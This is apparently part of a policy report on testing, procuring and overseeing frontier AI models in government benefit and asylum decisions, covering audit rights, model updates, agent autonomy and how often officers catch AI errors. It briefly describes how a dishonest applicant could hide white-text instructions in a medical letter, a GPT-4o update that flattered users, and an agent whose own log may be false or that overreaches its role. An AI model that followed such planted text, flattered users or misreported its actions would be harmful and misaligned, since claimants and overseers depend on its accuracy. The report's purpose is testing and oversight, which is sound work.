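| 5% | 8% | 1,055 | 2,110 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,207 | 4,414 |

A pilot with 100 files in each language would detect a doubling of the error rate only about 27% of the time. If it found no significant difference, the department could easily conclude that the product worked equally well in both languages when it did not.

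With 432 files in each language, the department would also be able to estimate each error rate to within about 2 percentage points for English and 3 for French. To get the overall rate, it has to weight the two rates by each language's share of its real caseload. If 80% of claims are in English, error rates of 5% in English and 10% in French give an overall rate of 6%, whereas pooling the test files would give 7.5%.

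If each officer needs 15 minutes per summary, marking 864 summaries twice takes 432 hours, or about 58 working days. Four officers could finish in three weeks, which fits within the guide's one to three months, though disagreements and the officer-written summaries would add time. The computing would cost very little by comparison. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that ends a test once its estimates are precise enough, and the same idea could save officers some marking. The team must fix the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping when the results look good will produce overly favourable results.

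A model may summarise French claims less well because of the language, or because the claims themselves are harder to summarise, since they may come from different regions or involve different benefits. Reviewers can separate the two explanations by having a professional translate some files and comparing the summaries of both versions.

Other groups are harder to compare. A random sample of 864 claims would include only about 43 from a group that makes up 5% of claimants, so the reviewers would need to draw extra files from that group. Departments often do not record a claimant's ethnicity. Reviewers could instead copy a file, change only the name or another detail that suggests the person's origin, and compare the two summaries. This method requires fewer files because the two versions are otherwise identical. If the change introduced an error in 4% of pairs and removed one in 1%, about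 430 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. The reviewers should also run some unchanged files twice, since a model can give different answers to the same input.

Testers should decide in advance which groups to compare. If they make ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

Reviewers can use the same method to test for the hidden-instruction problem by adding a line of white text to copies of medical letters and checking whether the summary changes. A changed summary would reveal the problem, but unchanged summaries would not rule it out. If the trick failed in 100 out of 100 files, it could still succeed up to 3% of the time, and a dishonest applicant could try other wordings.

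The main limit of a local test is that it can miss rare errors. If none of the 432 French summaries contained an error of the worst kind, such as attributing another person's diagnosis to the claimant, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, the department would need 2,995 files without such an error, and two officers would need about 1,500 hours to mark them.

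## Audit rights and contract terms

A department can test a hosted model on its own closed files much as any customer could. It needs the vendor's agreement for anything more, such as the vendor's internal test results, a retired version of the model, or permission to attack the model's safeguards. The fourth premise is that a government can obtain this access and enforce the agreed terms.

### The Directive's access clause

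The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive requires a department that uses proprietary software in an automated decision system to receive and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to access and test the system, and to authorise outside parties to review and audit it, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

A contract term requiring the vendor to deliver its software suits products that a department installs itself. If a client challenges a refusal two years later, staff can reinstall the version they used at the time, rerun the client's file and compare the results. An outside auditor could do the same without the vendor's help.

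The right to test applies only when the government needs access for a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. Peer review might count as an examination, but routine checks after launch probably do not, so a careful department would write those into the contract separately. The clause covers only automated decision systems, so a department that buys a chat licence for drafting has no duty to negotiate these rights when it signs.

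The wording probably changed in June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's November 2024 draft split the clause in two. One part would require departments to obtain and safeguard all released versions of the software components they use, whether proprietary or not. The other would keep the rights to test and to bring in outside auditors almost word for word. The Secretariat said it wanted the first part to cover software the government builds itself. The 2026 instructions for the AIA cite the access clause under its draft number, so the final text very probably kept the split, though its exact wording may differ.

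Older systems were only temporarily exempt from the new text. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a digital services firm, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for systems that departments developed or procured before 24 June 2025. This matches the date in the *Hill Times* summary, which makes that date more credible. A department whose existing contract lacked access rights would have had to ask for them mid-contract, when the vendor had little reason to agree.

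### Hosted models and open weights

When a vendor runs a model on its own servers, the department receives answers but no installed copy to keep. The nearest equivalent would be the model's weights, which developers guard closely because anyone who obtained them could run the model. The weights alone would not reproduce the product, because its behaviour also depends on the vendor's hidden instructions, safety filters and search tools, and on software that decides which model handles a request.

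A department could negotiate for substitutes. It could keep its own log of every input and output, with the model version and settings, and ask the vendor to keep each version available for as long as clients can appeal. It could also ask for a test account with the live account's settings, for outside auditors to use under a confidentiality agreement. The log is probably the most valuable, because a later rerun would not prove what an officer saw on the day. The contract should also allow hostile testing, because vendors' standard terms commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. That ban could cover a reviewer who hides instructions in a medical letter to see whether the model follows them.

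None of this amounts to delivery, and a department that rents a closed model probably could not meet that part of the clause as written, though it could ask for an exception. A department could also lose access it once had without triggering a new assessment, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide does not treat a change of hosting as a significant modification. For example, a department that moved an old system from its own servers to a vendor's cloud might give up its stored copy and still keep the system outside the Directive.

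Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, fit the clause much better. A department can store the file, record a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody has altered it, and give an auditor an identical copy. The version changes only when the department changes it. Running the model is harder, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. That is roughly what a server with eight high-end AI chips can hold, and a service for thousands of staff would need many such servers. A hosting company could run the model for the department, provided the department kept its own copy of the weights.

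Open-weight models rarely come with their training data, so the department would still struggle to answer the AIA's questions about it. The most capable models are closed, and several of the strongest open ones come from China, which may rule them out on security grounds. But a department may not need the most capable model to summarise benefit files, and being able to rerun an old case could justify some loss of quality.

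### How Ontario approved its AI scribes

When Ontario purchased AI scribes, it had the power to ask for evidence but did not insist on it. A scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and writes the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors that health care providers could buy from. The federal Directive did not apply, and a scribe is much simpler to buy than a general-purpose model because it performs one task.

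The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them. In the first stage, vendors attested that they met a list of mandatory requirements, including security controls. In the second, the agency scored them out of 530 points:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
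| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls, apart from the reports listed below | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Format of notes, including handling of several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Independent security audit (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
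| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A vendor needed 371 points to pass this stage, and no single criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, bias and all security criteria could still have reached 407, while a vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to reach exactly 371. The scoring therefore did more to protect local industry than patients, because presence in Ontario was worth more points than accuracy, bias and security combined.

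In the accuracy test, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate or rank the products, but they were enough to show that every product needed closer examination before approval.

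Even these results depended on trusting the vendors, who produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Nobody watched the software work, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and sent in the best note.

Vendors could submit either their security documents or a timeline for providing them later. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no independent security audit or certification, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments, although all 20 declared that they maintained the necessary documents. When a vendor sent a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor's account of how well its controls work, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They also accepted vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada, and asked vendors to describe their controls against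 bias without requiring test results.

The Auditor General of Ontario found that the vendor of a facial recognition service for verifying people's identity online had used a test sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population. The responsible ministry had the vendor's report but had not dealt with the gaps in it.

For the scribes, the audit recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, accuracy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. It also recommended annual independent security reports, evidence of bias testing, live demonstrations, and a feature that makes clinicians confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, arguing that the mandatory and technical criteria together gave these matters enough weight. This defence is weak because vendors passed the mandatory stage by attesting to their own compliance. Supply Ontario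 accepted minimum scores and bias test results for future purchases, but promised only to "consider" live demonstrations. It reported that all current scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report.

The Auditor General's office will check progress after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank. The institute also notes that clinicians can still choose their own tool, so better vetting by Supply Ontario would protect only the patients of clinicians who buy from its list.

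Supply Ontario had bargaining power because at least 20 vendors wanted its approval, and it could have turned away those that sent nothing. A federal department with a perfect access clause could fail in the same way if nobody asked for the documents or read them.

### What American agencies must ask for

The main US purchasing rule is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. OMB issued it on the same day as its memo on high-impact uses. M-25-22 applies to solicitations from October 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies must plan for moving their data to another supplier, avoid depending on one vendor, track how the AI performs and manage its risks.

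M-25-22 has no standard list of documents that every vendor must provide. Agencies must tell bidders when a planned use may be high-impact, so that vendors know they will have to support the safeguards. Contracts must also bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The memo exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. This makes sense for a spelling checker, but the exemption could also cover a new assistant in office software that can summarise a client's file.

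A second memo, aimed at political bias, is more specific about disclosure. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". It covers large language models that agencies buy, which must give truthful answers and stay ideologically neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists four things that agencies must request from vendors:

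- an acceptable use policy, which separates permitted uses of the model from prohibited ones;
- model, system or data cards, which summarise the training process, known risks and their mitigations, and benchmark scores;
- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report problem outputs.

ExecutiveGov reported that agencies that want more information can ask about a model's main training run (pre-training), its later refinement (post-training), evaluations, controls for organisations, and changes by third parties. They should not demand the model's weights. According to Government Executive (2025), the aim is to get enough information to judge how a vendor manages risk and whether it complies with the two principles.

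These documents would help a team complete an AIA. A card that summarises training and known risks gives a Canadian buyer information it would otherwise have to guess. But the vendor writes the card, the benchmarks do not use the agency's own files, and requesting documents does not give anyone the right to verify them. The larger developers already publish much of this material, so the memo may have more effect on companies that resell a model inside their own product.

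Government Executive reported that some experts saw the principles as a risk to free speech because they could exclude models whose output conflicts with the administration's positions. "Ideologically neutral" is also difficult to turn into a test that a vendor could pass or fail, and a contract term that nobody can measure gives the agency a lot of discretion.

It is too early to judge the memo's effect. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quoted one specialist, Arrieta, who thought the memo made it easier for purchasing staff to justify asking vendors harder questions but was unsure whether agencies would behave differently. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter on the subject in May, two months after the deadline. The guidance expires in December 2027.

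The General Services Administration went further in March 2026, with a draft clause for its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The clause would have required vendors to disclose the AI systems they use to perform a contract, including other companies' systems, and to report security incidents within 72 hours. It would have barred vendors from training models on government data, given the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose, and prohibited refusals based on the vendor's own discretionary policies. After industry objected, the agency extended the comment period and left the clause out of that spring's contract update, so the draft shows only what the largest buyer wanted.

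### The European Union's model clauses

European public buyers can start from model clauses that a network of procurement specialists drafted with the European Commission's support and revised in March 2025. One version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers other systems. Using the clauses is voluntary. A buyer attaches them to its main contract, which still has to cover price, liability and most intellectual property questions.

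The high-risk version would give a buyer most of what an impact assessment needs. The supplier must provide technical documentation and instructions for use, keep logs, and describe how it manages risks and governs its data. It must also help the buyer explain to individuals how the system contributed to a decision about them, and cooperate with audits by the buyer or its representative. An audit under the clauses checks whether the supplier has met its obligations, so the audit's value depends on how precisely the parties write them.

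This arrangement is harder to apply to frontier models because the supplier is often not the developer. A small software firm may sell a benefits office a tool built on another company's model. If the firm promises to document training data it has never seen, it will either break the promise or charge more to cover the risk. The developer could supply the facts, but it has no contract with the benefits office. The clauses therefore work only if the supplier has secured matching rights from the developer, which is hard for a small firm. The AI Act helps somewhat by requiring developers of general-purpose models to provide certain information to companies that build on them.

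| Instrument | Status | What the vendor has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's access clause | Binds departments; 2025 wording probably close to the draft | All released versions of the software, plus access for specific audits and investigations |
| M-25-22 | Binds US agencies for solicitations since October 2025 | No standard list; each contract sets what the agency needs |
| M-26-04 | Binds US agencies until December 2027 | Use policy, model or system cards, user resources, feedback channel; more on request |
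| General Services Administration clause | Draft of March 2026 | AI systems used in the contract, security incidents |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Voluntary | Technical documentation, instructions, logs, data governance, help with explanations; cooperation with audits |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

OMB tells agencies to request a vendor's acceptable use policy, and one such policy became the subject of a lawsuit involving the Defense Department. In 2025 the department awarded four contracts of up to $200 million, one of them to Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused to accept restrictions from a vendor and wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use.

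In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which goes beyond ending a contract because it restricts what other defence contractors may use in their work for the department. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the talks failing.

The government argues that Congress, the courts and the department's own rules should determine what the military may do, because voters can remove the politicians responsible but did not elect Anthropic. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses in question, but objected to a supplier that could withhold a tool during an operation. They also argued that a company able to change its model's behaviour could impair a system soldiers relied on.

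Anthropic replied that it had accepted all but two military uses. It considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to stay within the law offered little protection, because the law had not been updated for AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may lawfully buy. In its view, the government had used a power meant for threats such as foreign sabotage to punish an American company for disagreeing in public.

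In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the ruling still stood. Because each court considered a separate designation, Anthropic can win one case and remain excluded under the other designation.

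The appeals court's reasoning matters more to a civilian buyer than the weapons do. Every vendor of a hosted model can change how the model behaves, restrict its uses or withdraw it, and a contract can only limit when the vendor may do so. A department that rents a model for benefit files is just as dependent on its vendor, though the stakes are lower and it has much less power to retaliate.

A vendor's use policy can prevent a harmful use that no assessment would have examined, because national security systems fall outside the American risk rules and are exempt from Canada's Directive. But that protection lasts only while the vendor is willing to lose the sale. People under surveillance are not parties to the contract and could not enforce the policy themselves. A government that wants such a limit to survive a change of supplier has to put it in law or in its own rules.

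### Who can afford to refuse

The Defense Department could drop Anthropic because it had contracts with three other developers, though it still had to replace a model already in use. Its size helped, but having other suppliers probably mattered more. A department with a large budget that relies on a single product in its daily work may find it harder to refuse new terms than a small one that has not yet bought anything.

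A small buyer, such as a town seeking 50 licences, will normally have to accept a frontier vendor's standard terms or go without, and it may have no lawyer who can explain them. AMCTO's *AI in the Public Sector*, which draws lessons from the Ontario audit for municipalities, suggests that those without their own legal and IT teams work with their neighbours to share costs and resources. Joint purchasing would go further by giving them one larger contract to negotiate. A central body could buy jointly for federal departments too, provided it asks how they plan to use the product before it settles the terms.

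Nominal prices weaken a buyer's leverage over the vendor. An agency that pays $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise cannot withhold a meaningful payment if the vendor fails to provide test results. It can refuse to renew, but by then staff have built the product into their work. At an assumed $20 per user per month, an agency with 10,000 users would have to either pay $2.4 million a year or disrupt that work by removing the tool. The agency should therefore demand audit rights before it accepts the cheap first year.

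The small number of frontier developers limits competition, and departments can limit it further by asking for more than they need. A tender for the most capable model available may attract three or four credible bidders. A tender that specifies an acceptable error rate on French and English benefit files could also attract firms that use older or open-weight models, and some of those firms will accept an audit to win the work.

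Ontario's scribe purchase gives some evidence that vendors accept a government's terms when approval depends on it. Vendors lost points for asking to change the standard contract, and the 20 approved vendors averaged 47 of 53 points, so most must have asked for few changes or none. The result may not apply to frontier developers, which have many more customers and less need of any one province, but a buyer the size of a national government could try the same approach with audit rights.

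The fourth premise therefore holds for software that a department can install, including open-weight models, and for vendors that need the government's business. For a closed, hosted model, a government can realistically obtain documents, logs and permission to run its own tests, but it is unlikely to get the weights or an unrestricted audit. Enforcement is less certain than access, because the usual remedy for a serious breach is to stop using the product.

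Canada's exception process makes that threat less credible. A vendor has less reason to meet the access clause if it knows a department can ask to be excused from it. The review board that decides these requests could require evidence that the department sought other suppliers, and could limit each exception to the current contract. The department would then have to raise the missing rights again at renewal, with a record of what the vendor refused.

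## Model updates, agents and human oversight after purchase

An AIA and a peer review describe a system as it was at the time of assessment. The fifth premise is that this description stays true while officials use the system. It can become false if the vendor changes the model or the department gives the model new tools or new work. Departments then rely on their staff to notice wrong output, so the premise depends partly on how often staff notice it.

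### When a change requires a new assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide calls for a new AIA if a department significantly modifies a system that it built or bought after April 2020. The guide's examples of significant changes, such as upgraded analytical capabilities, concern older systems, but they are the best indication of what "significant" means. Retraining a model counts as a minor change, like routine maintenance, as long as it doesn't significantly affect what the system can do or how it works.

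The guide does not cover cases where a vendor replaces the model behind a hosted service. The table applies the guide's examples to changes that a buyer of a frontier model is likely to face.

| Change | New AIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor moves the same model to another data centre | No | The guide exempts a change of hosting location |
| Vendor adjusts the model or its safety filters under the same name | Depends on the effect | Comparable to retraining, but the department may not know about it |
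| Vendor replaces the model with a more capable successor | Yes | Upgrade to analytical capabilities |
| Vendor retires the model and the department moves to a smaller, cheaper one | Probably | Functioning changes, though the guide mentions only upgrades |
| Vendor adds web search or a tool for updating records | Yes | New functions |
| Officers start using the product for another benefit | Yes | The guide lists use for a related or different service |
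| Department rewrites its own instructions to the model | Depends on the effect | No example in the guide, but new instructions can alter a summary as much as a new model can |

The guide sets no threshold for "significant", so the department decides, and it has an incentive to call a change minor. Calling the switch to a successor model minor would be hard to defend, because the vendor will have advertised the new model as more capable.

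However, the new AIA may reveal very little, because the score depends mostly on the use and the data, and a new model changes neither. The federal pay assistant's score stayed the same even when the assistant moved from synthetic records to real ones, and a change of model would probably have had as little effect. The guide adds that departments may need to update their privacy, security, legal and Gender-based Analysis Plus documents. It does not mention repeating the peer review, the only step in which an outsider might test the new version.

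### How long a model version lasts

Developers publish the dates on which they will withdraw models from customers who build them into their own software. Four withdrawals by Anthropic and OpenAI give an idea of the pace:

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | About 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months | About 2½ months |
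| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months | Nearly 4 months |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | February 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5 months | 3 months |

If a version lasts a year, a department with a three-year contract will have to change models two or three times. If it has ten uses that each need an AIA, it would have to complete 20 to 30 new AIAs. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, while the federal guide to peer review suggests allowing one to three months for a review. So if a department wanted a new peer review for the replacement model, the old one could be retired before the review was finished.

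A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI offered software developers three dated versions of GPT-4o in 2024. In April 2025 it updated the GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. An AIA that named only "GPT-4o" would not have identified which version a department was using.

*AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by a campaign group and a university researcher, reports that Britain's Home Office uses GPT-4o for two asylum tools (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). One searches policy documents on applicants' home countries, and the other summarises asylum interviews. The Home Office rolled out the summariser in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though OpenAI still supplied the model to organisations that build their own software.

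A department can postpone a model update for a while. Microsoft's Azure cloud service has let customers upgrade automatically, upgrade when a version expires, or not upgrade at all, in which case their software stops working on the retirement date. A staff chat licence usually gives the buyer less choice. Only a department that holds a model's weights can keep the same version for as long as clients can appeal.

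### How much changes between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The model's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. This was more a change in formatting than a loss of ability, but software that expected the old format would still have failed.

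Newer versions of a model usually do better overall. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models on 459 questions about SNAP, the US food benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 led one comparison of 12 models with 68.1%, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, later led the main ranking with 76.9%. The gap is about 40 questions, though the test conditions may have differed. A newer version can also score higher overall while getting some questions wrong that the older one got right. If it gained 60 correct answers and lost 20, the net gain would still be 40, but clients who asked one of those 20 questions would be worse off.

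A department can find such errors by running the same closed files through both versions while both are available. Under the same assumptions as the test that changes only the name on a file, it would need the same sample of about 430 pairs. The department would learn much more from this comparison than from answering the questionnaire again, but the Directive does not specifically require it.

The fifth premise therefore fails for most hosted models unless the department does more than the rules require. An AIA's evidence about the model may be out of date within months, even though its description of how the department uses the model can stay accurate for years.

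### Canada's guide on agents

A vendor can also change a product by letting it act. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as sending an email or updating a record, and does not only produce text. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, issued in 2026, describes four degrees of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting:

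1. **Assistive:** the software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** it proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval.
3. **High autonomy:** it schedules the meeting from a general instruction, logs its actions and notifies the user.
4. **Adaptive autonomy:** it watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person.

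These levels are unrelated to the AIA's impact levels. An adaptive agent that books meeting rooms might not need an AIA, while an assistive one that recommends refusing a benefit would. The guide does not list separate duties for each degree of autonomy, but it warns that risk generally rises with autonomy.

Its first principle for agents is bounded autonomy. Departments should limit the data an agent can reach, the tools it can use and the actions it can take, and should show users a short list of what it may do. Where possible, an agent should start with permission only to read and draft. If it needs to send, publish, approve, spend or update something, the department should grant permission for that specific step and have a person confirm the action, unless the effect is demonstrably small and easy to reverse.

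The second principle is recoverability, which means that staff can pause an agent and return the system to a safe state. The guide recommends an off switch outside the agent and a full log that the agent cannot alter, because the agent's own account may be incomplete or false. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise, network monitoring outside the model's control first showed that something was wrong. Staff can restore an earlier version of a record, but they cannot take back a refusal letter that a claimant has read, so the guide advises departments to seek legal review of uses where they could not fully undo the agent's actions.

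One of the guide's examples shows how an agent can exceed its role without any new permission. A service agent is only supposed to draft replies, but the ticketing system automatically closes a case after certain replies, so some clients get incomplete service. In the well-managed version, the agent cannot send replies or change a case's status, and it pauses if it triggers a closure. The guide names no department and gives no figures, so the example is not evidence that this design works.

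The guide advises departments to reassess risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the relevant law or policy does. This is more specific than the Directive's reference to functionality and scope. For instance, a department that gave an agent permission to update benefit records would have to reconsider its safeguards even if the programme and the clients stayed the same. The list does not include a new version of the underlying model, although a new version with the same permissions may use them differently. The guide does recommend spot checks for gradual declines in quality, which could reveal such a change after it has happened.

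Most of the guide is advice. It uses "must" in a few places, such as for monitoring an agent's accuracy and security, but it sets no penalties and creates no approval process. If an agent helps to make an administrative decision, the department must follow the Directive, which includes completing an AIA and keeping it up to date. Privacy, security and records rules also apply to agents that don't help to make such decisions. Permission limits, unalterable logs and off switches are mostly recommendations that a department can decline, unless the Directive or one of these other rules requires something equivalent.

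### The human who makes the final decision

At impact levels III and IV, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive requires specific points at which humans can intervene, and a human must make the final decision. The 2024 draft would also require humans to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Neither text requires officers to read the original file or spend a minimum time on each decision, and neither requires the department to measure how many errors officers catch.

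The rule rarely applies, because few systems reach level III. Departments often keep an officer in the process anyway and present this as a safeguard, as the immigration department did when it refused Kémy Adé over invented job duties. Whether or not the rule requires an officer, the protection depends on how well the officer can spot a wrong answer.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that did little to test whether human reviewers catch AI errors. Decision-makers in two units logged 334 cases with an AI summary of the interview and 95 without one. Those with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, and a check of sample decisions found similar quality in both groups. But technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete,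 so the pilot could not show whether decision-makers would have noticed those faults themselves.

The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made them slower to verify. None of the 11 people interviewed after the second phase thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of such influence, and the summaries presumably saved a third of the reading time because people read less, or less closely.

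In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), began by citing the "Human in the Loop" principle, under which the tool assists decision-makers and cannot decide a claim. This suggests that a person will see the summary, but not that it will be accurate. If specialists no longer screen every summary and the pilot's error rate holds, caseworkers will receive a faulty summary for about one in 11 asylum interviews.

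### How often people catch the errors

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment on AI advice and public benefits. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21.

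Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots got 57% and those with the most accurate 76%, so the advice helped on average. The harm appears in the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
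| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Most caseworkers answered the easy questions correctly unless the chatbot gave them a wrong answer. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, but accuracy also fell by more than half on the medium questions. Caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one, with a correlation of 0.04 between its perceived and actual accuracy.

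A department could easily misread results like these. On the 35 questions, a chatbot that was right only about 36% of the time would leave average accuracy unchanged, and a more accurate one would raise it. Managers could therefore truthfully report that officers make better decisions with the tool, even if those officers failed to correct most of its errors.

The participants had less training in the rules than the officials who decide claims. They were asked not to consult other sources, and more than a third failed an attention check. An officer with the client's file open could do better, but might not if they had 40 files to finish that day.

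Other studies have found similar results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from a fair one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and a similar share of the omissions.

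An older study is more encouraging, though it addressed a different question. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They also found no sign that the civil servants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, a pattern they had seen among ordinary citizens. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. Even without automation bias, officials can still miss an algorithm's errors, as they can a colleague's.

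Suppose that 6% of the summaries in a benefits programme contain a material error and that officers catch a third of these. Then officers still decide 4% of claims using a summary with a material error, or 4,000 a year in a programme with 100,000 claims a year. A second officer with the same detection rate would reduce this to about 2.7%, but only if that officer also caught a third of the errors the first had missed. Both would probably miss the errors that look plausible.

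A second AI system used to check the first may overlook omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing facts than false ones. It tested five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and several votes on each note, but none made the models reliable at judging a single note. A missing fact can be just as damaging in a benefit file, where a claim may fail because the summary left out the one symptom that met the legal test.

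### A checklist for oversight

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a voluntary self-assessment listing features that make human oversight more likely to work. The checklist does not test legal compliance, but it is much more demanding than the Canadian rule on final decisions because it covers the conditions in which people work and whether their oversight has any effect.

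An institution that follows this guidance would measure how many errors staff detect and how often they override the system. It would cap each person's workload, record how long they take to react, and have more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. Staff would have the authority to halt the whole system without risking their jobs. They would also sometimes decide cases without the system, to check that they still can. When the system changes, the institution would reconsider its oversight, since staff trained on an old version may be watching for the wrong mistakes.

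The most useful item for frontier models is regularly planting errors. A department could slip 60 altered summaries into officers' work and correct them before anyone made a real decision. If officers found 20, the estimated detection rate would be 33%, with a plausible range of about 23% to 46%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to reject a claim that officers catch nearly everything. Repeating the exercise after each model update would show whether their performance had changed. Officers who know that some summaries contain planted errors may read more carefully, which inflates the estimate but also protects clients.

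The EDPS also warns against using people to compensate for a bad system. The checklist treats the need for frequent intervention to avoid harm as a design fault, and advises against using the software until it is fixed. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, noted in a March 2026 draft that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A voluntary checklist is unlikely to make practice more consistent where nobody asks for the results.

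### Telling others when something goes wrong

Other departments can learn from an error that one officer catches only if they hear about it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 draft requires departments to record complaints and overrides, but this duty has no deadline and does not require them to tell the Secretariat, the affected clients or other users of the same model. The 2023 text does not require an incident report either. Federal privacy rules do require departments to report serious privacy breaches, but a summary that leaves out a diagnosis may not count as such a breach.

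Vendors learn of faults from all their customers and are often the first to know. Canada's access clause lets the government examine a system for an investigation, but it does not oblige the vendor to report faults. The American draft clause would have required vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours, though it might not have covered a model that became worse at reading French without notice. From December 2027, when the EU's postponed rules apply, public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to report any serious incident immediately to the provider and the authorities.

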